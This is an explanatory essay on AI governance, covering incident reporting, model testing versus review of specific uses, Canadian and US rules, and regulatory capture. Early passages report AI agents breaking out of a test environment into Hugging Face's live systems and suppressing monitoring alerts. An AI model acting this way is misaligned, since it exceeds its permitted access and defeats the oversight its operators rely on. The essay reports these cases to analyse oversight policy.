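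Volunteers and international bodies have tried to fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, which anyone can search, has collected cases since 2020, and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans the news for incidents. The centre cited more than 10,000 incidents recorded by news outlets since 2014. These collections are useful for finding examples, but they mostly contain incidents that journalists noticed. The earlier warnings inside OpenAI could not have appeared in such a database until the company chose to describe them.

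### Would a report come too late?

Incident reports, like monitoring, may reveal a danger only after a disaster. This is a strong objection to rules that cover only harm that has already happened, as most of California's do. The objection is weaker when rules cover near misses, because large accidents often follow smaller, similar incidents, as the crash of TWA 514 did.

OpenAI's agents also showed warning signs, but whether a mandatory report would have been due before the break-in depends on the deadline. If a law had required OpenAI to report what its staff found on 5 July, a 15-day limit would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's live systems. If the law had covered the events of late May, even a 15-day limit would have expired before the break-in.

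A timely report would have helped only if someone competent had read it and acted. OpenAI's staff knew about the compromised system, fixed what they thought was wrong and resumed testing two days later. An outsider might have been more cautious or accepted the company's assurance that it had solved the problem. Publication also doesn't guarantee that others will learn from an incident. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and UK AISI's test agents targeted real organisations between 25 and 28 July.

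Reporting also does little about an attacker who runs a model on a private computer, because no company sees the near misses. It is much more promising for agents that escape from test environments, since they tend to fail repeatedly and leave records.

### Would companies stop talking?

Companies may also say less if their reports can end up in court. Boone reports that Bonta's California lawsuit draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its admission that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at a competing company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to publish less.

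But candour was already limited when reporting was voluntary. If the complaint's figures are right, OpenAI had left at least 53 losses of control undisclosed. Fear of lawsuits may have been one reason. If so, a better regime would need to reduce that fear as well as require reports.

Aviation does this without giving companies general immunity. The safety board's conclusions about an accident can't be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages, although the underlying facts can. An AI law could copy that rule and also protect staff who promptly report an accidental near miss, while punishing companies that conceal serious incidents. Prosecutors could still bring a case like California's, but they would have to prove it with their own evidence.

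The confidential part would be harder to copy. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, so NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report and the report will still be useful. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an account of 1,200 agents in a hacking test would identify OpenAI almost at once. California will face this problem when it prepares its first anonymised summary. If officials include enough detail for other developers to learn from an incident, readers will often be able to guess which company was involved.

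## Should oversight examine each use of a model rather than the model itself?

Some critics of model testing think most oversight should examine products in the setting where they are used because, in their view, a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. In this kind of deployment-context review, a hospital can test a letter-writing assistant on its own records to see whether it gets doses wrong before any patient depends on the result.

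### The argument that safety depends on the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in March 2024 in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and it has four steps:

1. Whether a model's output does harm usually depends on what somebody does with it.
2. The model has no information about that, and a person with bad intentions can withhold it.
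3. The model therefore can't distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with the same wording. It has to answer both or refuse both.
4. So most defences against misuse have to be outside the model, and a test of the model alone can't establish that it is safe.

An email asking a colleague to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary in an office. It becomes a phishing attack if the attachment contains malicious software, which the model never sees. A model that refused to write any such email would be of little use in an office. Email scanners work better than refusals because they examine the attachment or link itself.

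A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and then add misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to make because they are harmful however they are used. They also leave people's reliance on flawed medical advice out of their argument, since they think studying the model makes sense there. The hospital's wrong dose is closer to flawed advice than to misuse, so their argument doesn't by itself show that the hospital needs a separate review.

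The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that an engineer who tests an aircraft engine knows roughly how airlines will use it and can judge whether it is safe for that purpose, while testers of a general-purpose model lack this knowledge. The institute concludes that nobody can evaluate an AI system's safety "in a vacuum", and says an assessment should also cover how the system changes its users' behaviour. Besides powers to block releases, the institute wanted UK AISI to develop tests of particular products with each sector's regulators. It suggested studying Red Box, an AI tool that the British government was piloting.

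### Dangers that go wherever the model goes

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures should apply to the model and others to the product or its setting, and that it takes skill to decide where each belongs.

Help with biological weapons is the clearest case for checking the model. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information was already on the internet, that the hard part was the laboratory work, and that most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology. The last point still holds, but UK AISI's later studies of viral recovery and of novices in the laboratory have weakened the first two. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* notes that Anthropic could not rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Anthropic was being cautious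 about an uncertain risk, not reporting that the model gave such help.

Reviewing individual uses would be a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon. A hospital, a school and a law firm could each review their own product and correctly conclude that nobody there was likely to make one, and an attacker would not ask for a review. A single test of the model can find an ability that thousands of these reviews would miss. For an open-weight model, the test has to come before publication, because nobody can reliably monitor the copies afterwards, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains.

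The two sides disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor want red teaming to continue, as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They want outsiders to lead it, because a developer that proved its own model could carry out a complex attack would then have to admit to releasing it knowingly. The two sides disagree over whether a bad result should hold back the model or prompt other people to strengthen their defences. Strengthening defences works well against phishing, since email scanners already exist, but less well against a new virus, because developing a vaccine could take much longer than developing the model.

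Developers can also supply some of the missing context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes giving only verified users answers that could be used for good or harm. A biologist at a known laboratory might then get help that an anonymous user would not. Anthropic already does something similar with Mythos and Fable. This weakens the second step of the argument, although a verified user can still have bad intentions.

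It therefore makes sense to test the model for abilities that would be dangerous almost anywhere, and to review a specific use when the harm depends on local records, instructions and staff, as the hospital's wrong dose does.

### Reviewing the hospital's assistant

The figures for this hospital are invented, but published studies give some idea of what is realistic.

The hospital first writes down the intended use: the assistant will draft letters for adults leaving general wards and will not recommend treatment. The hospital also needs to know how well doctors write these letters without it. Suppose they write 20,000 letters a month and 100 of those, or 0.5%, contain a wrong dose.

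A mistake in a discharge letter could harm the patient, mislead the family doctor who acts on the letter, and get the junior doctor who signed it into trouble. Patients who take many medicines are at most risk, so the trial should include plenty of them, but it could easily include too few. In the week that Mehri and colleagues studied, the Dutch hospital discharged 1,065 patients, but only 300 had a finished letter from a doctor, and the study used 292 of those. If complicated cases took longer to write up, the sample was easier than the hospital's normal work.

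**Tools and permissions.** The reviewers then check which records the assistant can read and what it can change. The Dutch tool received laboratory results only if somebody mentioned them in a clinical note. A reviewer would want to know whether this hospital's assistant can read current prescriptions, because otherwise it might copy a dose that a doctor changed yesterday. The assistant should be able to save a draft, but not send a letter or alter a prescription.

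Some faults are easiest to fix by changing the product that uses a model rather than the model itself. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* found an average of 2.84 mistakes per summary in 25 AI-written German summaries. A third of the summaries gave the wrong age, because the model had to work it out from dates. The paper suggested calculating the age with ordinary software and giving it to the model.

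A doctor's signature protects the patient only if the doctor notices mistakes. *For the record*, a review of tools that write clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is missing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft. At that rate, editing 20,000 letters a month would take 1,500 hours, and if a hospital hasn't allowed for that time, the checks will probably be rushed.

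Trust in the tool can make checking worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the results can't be used to predict how many wrong doses doctors would miss. But they suggest that hiring experienced staff would only partly solve the problem.

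The hospital now needs a local trial to measure how often the assistant drafts a wrong dose and how often doctors catch one. Pharmacists compare 800 drafts with the full patient records and find 10 wrong doses, or 1.25%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.3%. The hospital also plants 100 wrong doses in practice drafts, mixes these with correct drafts, and asks doctors to review them all. The doctors catch 80 of the 100 wrong doses.

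The number of wrong doses reaching patients is the number of letters, times the share of drafts with a wrong dose, times the share of those errors that doctors miss. Here that is 20,000 × 0.0125 × 0.2, or 50 a month, half as many as before. If doctors catch only 60% of the errors, as many wrong doses reach patients as before the assistant was introduced, and if they catch fewer than that, more do.

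| Share of wrong doses that doctors catch | Wrong doses reaching patients each month (1.25% of drafts wrong) | The same, after an update (2% of drafts wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 80 |
| 60% | 100 | 160 |
| 40% | 150 | 240 |

Trials don't always measure both a model and its use. Mehri and colleagues found that both reviewers would trust 85.3% of the AI summaries for routine use, compared with 95.5% of the doctors' versions. They switched off editing to judge the tool alone, but doctors who use it on the wards must review and edit every draft. The study therefore measured the quality of the drafts but not of the letters that patients receive.

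Trials can also be very small. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a tool that researchers developed with records of 52 hospital stays at a London NHS trust, keeping nine for the final test. That may be enough for early development, but even if all nine letters were perfect, more than a quarter of all the letters the tool writes could still contain a fault.

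The hospital could approve the assistant on condition that doctors keep catching at least 70% of planted errors, which leaves some margin above 60%. It should repeat that test every few months. Checking signed letters is not very informative, because a random sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three wrong doses if all was well and about five if the benefit had disappeared. A simpler condition would be to keep the AI away from medication changes, as the designers did at Chelsea and Westminster.

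The supplier should have to warn the hospital before it changes the model, the prompt or the connection to patient records, so that the hospital can repeat the trial. Only a new trial would show whether the change had made errors more common. If an update raised the share of drafts with a wrong dose to 2%, doctors would have to catch 75% of the errors just to match the old letters, and the 70% condition would no longer be strict enough.

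### What Canada requires

Canada's federal government has required a similar assessment since April 2019 for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them, for example about immigration. Departments complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. If a department gets at least 80% of the precaution points, the system's risk score falls by 15%. The final score puts the system at one of four impact levels, from little to very high.

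Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it in level III. With 62 points for precautions, its score would drop to 76.5, or 45%, which would put it in level II. Systems at level II or above need outside peer review, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

Departments complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and again before they start using it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires them to publish the final result and update it on a schedule, as well as whenever the system's functions or scope change.

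One serious weakness is the instruction that a department must choose the lowest-scoring option when it doesn't know the answer to a question. On risk questions, not knowing the answer therefore makes a system look safer. A department that bought a product from a secretive supplier could get a better rating than one that had investigated its own system thoroughly.

Publishing the assessments has helped some of the people affected. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an immigration lawyer who reads them to understand how software influences decisions about clients, including whether they can work or must separate from a spouse. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the police and the employment and transport agencies are among those that have completed assessments, and that officials have revised the criteria over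 the years. This is evidence that departments use the process, but not that they use it every time or that it prevents bad decisions.

### What American agencies have to do

The American government also has binding rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) gave most agencies a year to apply seven safeguards to every "high-impact" use or stop using the system. They had to:

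- test it before use
- assess its likely effects
- monitor it
- train the staff who operate it
- provide human oversight
- let people appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public

A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety.

The rules allow an agency that can't examine the underlying model to send it requests and study the answers. A buyer can therefore test a product without the special access that UK AISI has to negotiate with developers. The rules also require a new assessment after a significant change. But small pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive individual safeguards, for example if they would seriously impede critical work.

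Agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 12% of them as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. They decided that another 110, which the rules presumed to be high-impact, were not. Many justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, thinks this wording is hard to apply and could be a loophole. She says it would be easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision. Under the "principal basis" test, an agency could argue that an AI-drafted discharge letter is the doctor's work because a doctor signs it, even if the doctor barely reads the draft.

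For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April 2026 deadline. The Labor Department said it had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact systems in use, and withdrew or retired four others. The Energy Department removed the high-impact label from two systems, including Microsoft's Copilot, exempting them from the requirements. Several departments neither answered nor published an update, including the Commerce Department, which runs the American centre for testing frontier models.

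The rules seem to have had some effect, since agencies stopped or withdrew several systems around the deadline. But most of this evidence comes from forms the agencies filled in themselves, and a completed entry for "pre-deployment testing" doesn't show whether the test was any good.

### The chat tools that nobody classed as high-impact

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which provides health care to veterans, reported 215 of the government's 445 high-impact uses of AI, more than any other agency, according to Government Executive (2026). But it missed an important one. *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, published in June 2026 by the department's internal watchdog, the VA Office of Inspector General, found that staff were using two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, for clinical work without the safeguards for high-impact AI.

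The department had applied those safeguards to a specialised tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes. But staff could do much the same job by pasting clinical information into a chat tool and writing their own instructions. The inspectors found 135 such instructions in a sharing app, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising patients' care. Nobody tested these centrally for errors. The department also did not label the notes that AI had helped to write, so its safety staff could not look for patterns of mistakes in them.

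The department's AI leaders and the inspectors disagreed about how serious this was. The leaders compared the chat tools to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for what they did with them. The inspectors called the comparison flawed, because a search engine finds existing pages while a chat tool writes new text that can go into a patient's record. The inspectors have the better argument, because a note that contains an invented symptom is dangerous whichever tool produced it.

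It is unknown whether any patient was harmed. The inspectors searched a safety reporting system that receives about 180,000 submissions a year and found no mention of AI. That could mean that the tools caused no harm, or that they did and staff didn't recognise AI's part in it. The department's patient safety lead for AI said that a manager might record what happened to the patient without identifying the tool. The case is therefore good evidence that oversight failed, but not that patients were injured.

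Testing the underlying models before release could not have prevented this failure, because the problem was how the department had built them into its work. Rules for each use didn't prevent it either, because they took effect only when somebody applied the right label. One leader told the inspectors that the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Under the Office of Management and Budget's memo, agencies are to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but they must also take precautions in proportion to the risk. The department has since accepted the recommendations, one only in principle, and aims to carry them out by April 2027.

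### Can medical-device law do the job?

Labels matter in medical-device law too. Regulators examine a product for the purpose its manufacturer intends, which is closer to reviewing its use than to testing a general-purpose model. But that purpose also determines whether the law applies at all. Mehri and colleagues reasoned that the Dutch tool fell outside the law because it supported documentation rather than diagnosis or treatment. Yet a wrong dose in one of its letters could do as much harm as a wrong dose from the registered British tool.

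Medical device law also can't replace the hospital's own trial. A manufacturer can show that its product works in general, but it won't know how much time the hospital's doctors have to check each letter.

### Was this route neglected?

In Britain, reviewing each use was the official policy before the government had a model-testing body. A white paper in March 2023 left AI to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and communications. They would apply five broad principles, including safety and fairness, within their own sectors, at first without a new law. The white paper argued for regulating AI's uses rather than the technology itself, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a year later. In April 2023, ministers announced the taskforce that later became UK AISI.

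Most of the money went to the taskforce, which initially received £100 million. Regulators were later promised £10 million to prepare for AI, which would have been £1 million each if ten regulators had shared it equally. UK AISI now receives £66 million a year. GRIP's *New report questions credibility of UK approach to AI regulation* describes an Ada Lovelace Institute report that raised questions about gaps in the regulators' coverage and resources.

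This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Regulators can also spend part of their ordinary budgets on AI, the taskforce's money was originally meant to support the adoption of AI as well as its safety, and testing frontier models requires expensive computing power. Even so, the regulators were responsible for the vast majority of AI systems and received much less new money, so the claim of neglect is fair with respect to British funding.

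It is less fair as a description of the law in North America. Canadian and American agencies must review certain uses of AI, while developers in the United States can still decline to have their models tested. But the review rules cover only the governments' own use. A private hospital in Chicago could buy the same letter-writing assistant without following them.

It is also unclear whether more money would have done much good. *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (Horton, 2026) reports that the institute found "little evidence" about whether measures to govern AI achieve their aims. Governments tend to count published principles and completed risk assessments, which are easier to measure than harm prevented. UK AISI can at least point to specific safeguards that OpenAI strengthened after AISI's tests. To make a comparable case for reviewing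 each use, a regulator would need figures like those in the hospital example, showing how many wrong doses reached patients with and without the assistant.

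## Did AI companies' view of risk decide the governments' choice?

Britain gave its model testers far more new money than it gave the regulators who oversee AI in places such as hospitals and banks. It also seems never to have built the public service for reporting harms that its plan for the AI Safety Institute had suggested. Neither decision followed from a lack of legal powers. The AI companies and the researchers around them probably influenced which dangers officials looked for, but there is much less evidence that sharing the companies' view of those dangers led either government to choose testing.

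### What cognitive capture means

In 2008 the economist Willem Buiter used the term "cognitive regulatory capture" for officials who absorb an industry's aims and outlook "as if by osmosis". He was writing about the Federal Reserve's response to the growing financial crisis. The law professor James Kwak calls much the same thing cultural capture. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes three routes by which it can happen:

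- Identity: regulators trust people they see as members of their own group.
- Status: regulators defer to people with wealth, prestige or impressive credentials.
- Relationships: regulators are reluctant to harm people they know and expect to meet again.

Kwak gives an example of identity from 2010, when staff from a new American consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive mistook someone else in the room for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, explaining that they worked for a bank regulator. As for status, researchers in one experiment labelled some people "stars" after a trivia quiz, although they had chosen them more or less at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Relationships favour whoever turns up most often, and in early 2011 the head of the agency that regulates American derivatives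 said that probably more than 90% of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

Cognitive capture differs from lobbying and from reliance on experts. Suppose an AI company tells an official that a long review would let China catch up. If the official gives way to avoid a fight, the lobbying has worked. If the official asks the company's engineers how to test a model, checks what they say and would change course on better evidence, that is reliance on experts. A captured official believes the engineers partly because of who they are, and would have questioned the same argument from a stranger. Kwak thinks capture is harder to reverse than corruption, because a corrupt regulator will accept a better offer, while a captured one may not know where their belief came from.

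Kwak expects capture to be strongest when an industry has high status and a purpose that regulators admire, when regulators resemble people in the industry and mix with them socially, and when the questions are technical. Frontier AI fits this description very well, which makes it likely that capture occurred but doesn't show that it did.

Kwak accepts that proving cultural capture will be impossible in most cases, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. In *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), he says the hard part was distinguishing it from plain ideology. An agency may also agree with an industry because, on that question, the industry's interest and the public's are the same. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter calls the standards of evidence in this field "rather low".

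Carpenter, who also co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, suggests in ProMarket comparing a policy with the intent of the statute behind it. That comparison isn't possible here, because neither Parliament nor Congress had passed a law specifying what the new testers should look for.

### What 17 interviews found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct study of capture in AI policy. The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly about the United States, and asked how companies were influencing policy. Experts named agenda-setting (steering officials towards some problems and away from others) in 15 interviews and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. They named influence over academics in ten, the selective release of information in nine, and the status of technology executives and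 engineers in seven.

An expert at a British think tank said companies could use workshops and presentations to influence which AI harms seemed important. Another interviewee thought the companies' voluntary safety commitments in effect set the agenda for regulation. Both are plausible ways for an industry's categories of risk to reach a government.

However, most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had been captured. None suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak says bank regulators identified with banks. Most worried that companies would secure weak rules or none at all, which could result from ordinary lobbying as much as from cognitive capture.

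Wei and colleagues did not choose their experts at random, and they left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The only two interviewees they list under government were a current and a former congressional staffer, so the study offers little evidence about what happened inside the testing bodies. Interviews like these can show which channels of influence experts have noticed, but not whether officials would have decided differently without that influence.

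### Did officials do what a captured government would do?

If cognitive capture explains the choice, we would expect officials to have adopted the companies' list of dangers, hired people close to the companies, and passed over measures the companies disliked, even cheap ones.

The dangers listed in the British plan of November 2023 fit fairly well with the idea that AI companies' view of risk decided the government's choice. The plan covered many of the dangers that researchers from AI companies and other organisations had proposed testing for that May. Security officials would probably have thought of weapons and hacking on their own. The inclusion of autonomous replication is stronger evidence of the researchers' influence, because ARC Evals had begun testing for it only about a year earlier. But the plan also included bias, psychological harm and damage to democracy, so it wasn't confined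 to catastrophes.

Most of the Frontier AI Taskforce's staff and partners had close ties to the AI companies. The Taskforce made it a core goal to give its researchers the resources they would have at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI, so it seems to have taken the companies as its standard for a good laboratory. But it would have hired much the same people for their expertise alone, since few others had ever tested a frontier model. The Taskforce promised to follow its department's normal rules on conflicts of interest, though such rules mainly cover money and jobs and can't stop people from trusting former colleagues.

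Not everyone in that circle took the companies' side. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join because they want to protect the environment, which makes them harder for industry to win over. Many of Britain's recruits also joined for the mission, and were paid less than they would have been in industry. Some researchers who had argued for testing wanted compulsory audits, and METR did not think a company should decide alone whether to release a very dangerous model. If officials absorbed anyone's outlook, it was that of a research community that included both company staff and their critics.

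The best evidence for regulatory capture is that Britain neglected cheap measures, above all a voluntary service for reporting AI failures. However, there is little sign that companies objected to such a service, so the government may have neglected it more out of indifference than because of company influence.

The companies' view less easily explains why governments chose testing models over reviewing each use of AI. Some of Wei's interviewees said that companies had pushed for rules on particular uses instead of on general-purpose models, because this would move duties from developers to their customers. If a government had adopted the companies' view, it would have made use-based regulation its main policy. Britain did so on paper, but gave most of the new money to the people testing models.

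Some company leaders asked for stronger rules than they got. Sam Altman, for example, proposed licensing in 2023. But Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, so officials may have heard less support than the public did. By 2025, Altman publicly opposed mandatory approval.

Some companies were also slow to give the British institute the access they had promised, which suggests that they did not see it as simply friendly to them. The government was reluctant to name these companies, but this may be because officials needed their consent, not because officials sympathized with them.

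### A divided industry in Washington

The clearest example of industry influence on testing policy is the American order that Trump refused to sign in May 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the draft. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposed it because he feared that a voluntary review would work like a licence and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

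Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between the night before the planned signing and the next morning. Semafor adds that opponents of the order found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. But Musk and Meta say that the conversations with Trump took place only after he had dropped the order, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

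Whatever the timing, the companies lobbied on both sides, so officials had no single company view to adopt. One of Axios' sources also said that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the callers may have confirmed what he already thought.

Trump's own supporters wanted more oversight. Kahn cites a poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block models that threatened national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published the poll, so the exact figures warrant some caution. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had also asked him to have powerful models tested and approved.

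Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested a system like the FDA's, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media. The weaker order that Trump signed in June directed agencies to design the framework "with AI developers", according to the Federal Register. The law firm King & Spalding quotes a White House post saying that government oversight of AI models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

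In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of corporate influence in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act and three AI summits. They found 249 examples, and the claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. The count can't show whether any of these examples changed a decision, but it suggests that companies mostly argued against binding rules in general. That would better explain why the testing system is weak than why governments preferred testing to monitoring.

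Cognitive capture also poorly explains why this administration returned to testing. It had dismantled much of Biden's AI policy and dismissed many of the fears behind it. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, attributes the change to pressure over national security, especially cybersecurity. By 5 May the American centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that day it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Officials who suddenly feared cyberattacks therefore had a method and a staff ready. The people who promoted testing in 2023 may have influenced these officials in this indirect way, even though the officials had never accepted the earlier arguments.

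Carvao notes that since 2023 China has required security assessments of AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Those rules can't plausibly be attributed to OpenAI's influence. They serve censorship as well as safety, so they aren't the same policy as the testing discussed here, but they show that a state can want to examine AI early for its own reasons.

### Comparing the explanations

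| Explanation | What it explains well | What it explains badly |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capture | Officials' quick acceptance of new categories of risk, such as autonomous replication | The return to testing by an administration that had rejected those ideas |
| Lobbying | The weakening of the American order between May and June 2026 | The failure of Altman's request for licensing |
| Scarce expertise | Whom Britain hired | The lack of a simple public reporting service |
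| Lack of legislation | Why testing was voluntary | The neglect of other measures that needed no law |
| National security priorities | The focus on weapons and hacking, and the American return to testing | Britain's early plans to study bias and psychological harm |
| Merit of the method | Testing for dangers that would be disastrous to discover after release | The small sums spent on finding faults in products |

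Several of these factors probably contributed. Without a law, neither government could have gone much beyond voluntary tests, and security priorities explain most of what the testers looked for.

Testing also has real merit, but in 2023 nobody knew how well such tests worked. Officials had to rely on a good argument and on their trust in the people making it. Kwak expects identity, status and relationships to matter most in such situations, so cognitive capture may have made officials more confident in testing than the evidence justified.

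### Did governments really neglect monitoring and incidents?

The charge of neglect applies to the British government and the American federal government, but not to every government. The EU has put monitoring and incident reporting into law, although it has postponed many of the duties. The law firm Pillsbury notes that New York and California have passed a series of laws on frontier models, including duties to report incidents.

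The companies also lobbied in Europe. Wei's interviewees described attempts to widen the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold for its strictest rules. The EU still passed a binding law, so company influence alone can't explain why Britain and Washington did not. The EU started work on its law in 2021, before the current testing bodies existed, which supports the explanation based on legislation.

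Agencies with stronger powers also use testing. Araujo and colleagues found that the EU AI Office treats evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity, even though its mandate is far stronger than those of the British and American institutes. This is some evidence that the method has merit, although ideas from the same researchers who influenced those institutes could also have reached Brussels.

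California's law defines incidents mainly by the catastrophic dangers that model testers study, so a shared view of risk may have narrowed incident reporting there without preventing it. The companies aren't solely responsible for that view, since OpenAI had opposed the law.

### What evidence could settle the question?

Internal documents would help most in answering this question. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) describes an email from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation of Goldman Sachs. One of the agency's lawyers wanted to pursue senior executives, but the official in charge of the team argued for leniency, describing people accused in such cases as "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak treats this as a smoking gun because it reveals sympathy with a whole class of defendants, though he admits that the agency might also have doubted it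 could win a broader case.

The equivalent for AI would be the British government's papers from 2023, including early drafts of the plan for the institute, cost estimates for each option and notes of meetings with companies. These might show why officials did so little about the public reporting service. If officials lacked the staff, scarce expertise would be the better explanation. If a company objected and they gave way, the explanation would be lobbying. If nobody objected and officials assumed that everyday failures were unimportant, the case for cognitive capture would be much stronger, particularly if they had taken that assumption from the companies.

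A government could also give the same evidence to two groups, one of people who have worked at AI companies and one of people from hospitals, consumer protection and the security services, and ask each to rank the dangers. A large difference would show that recruitment affects priorities, but it wouldn't show which group was right. As the EU AI Office begins to use its powers, its choices will show whether a body that can compel companies to cooperate looks for the same dangers as one that can't.

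Governments don't need to wait for proof before taking precautions. Wei and colleagues found that many of their interviewees saw little hope that targeted measures would prevent cultural capture. Kwak is somewhat more optimistic and suggests recruiting regulators from more varied backgrounds and giving someone inside the agency the job of arguing against its assumptions. In 2023, someone in that role could have asked the new institute who would collect reports of harm from the public.
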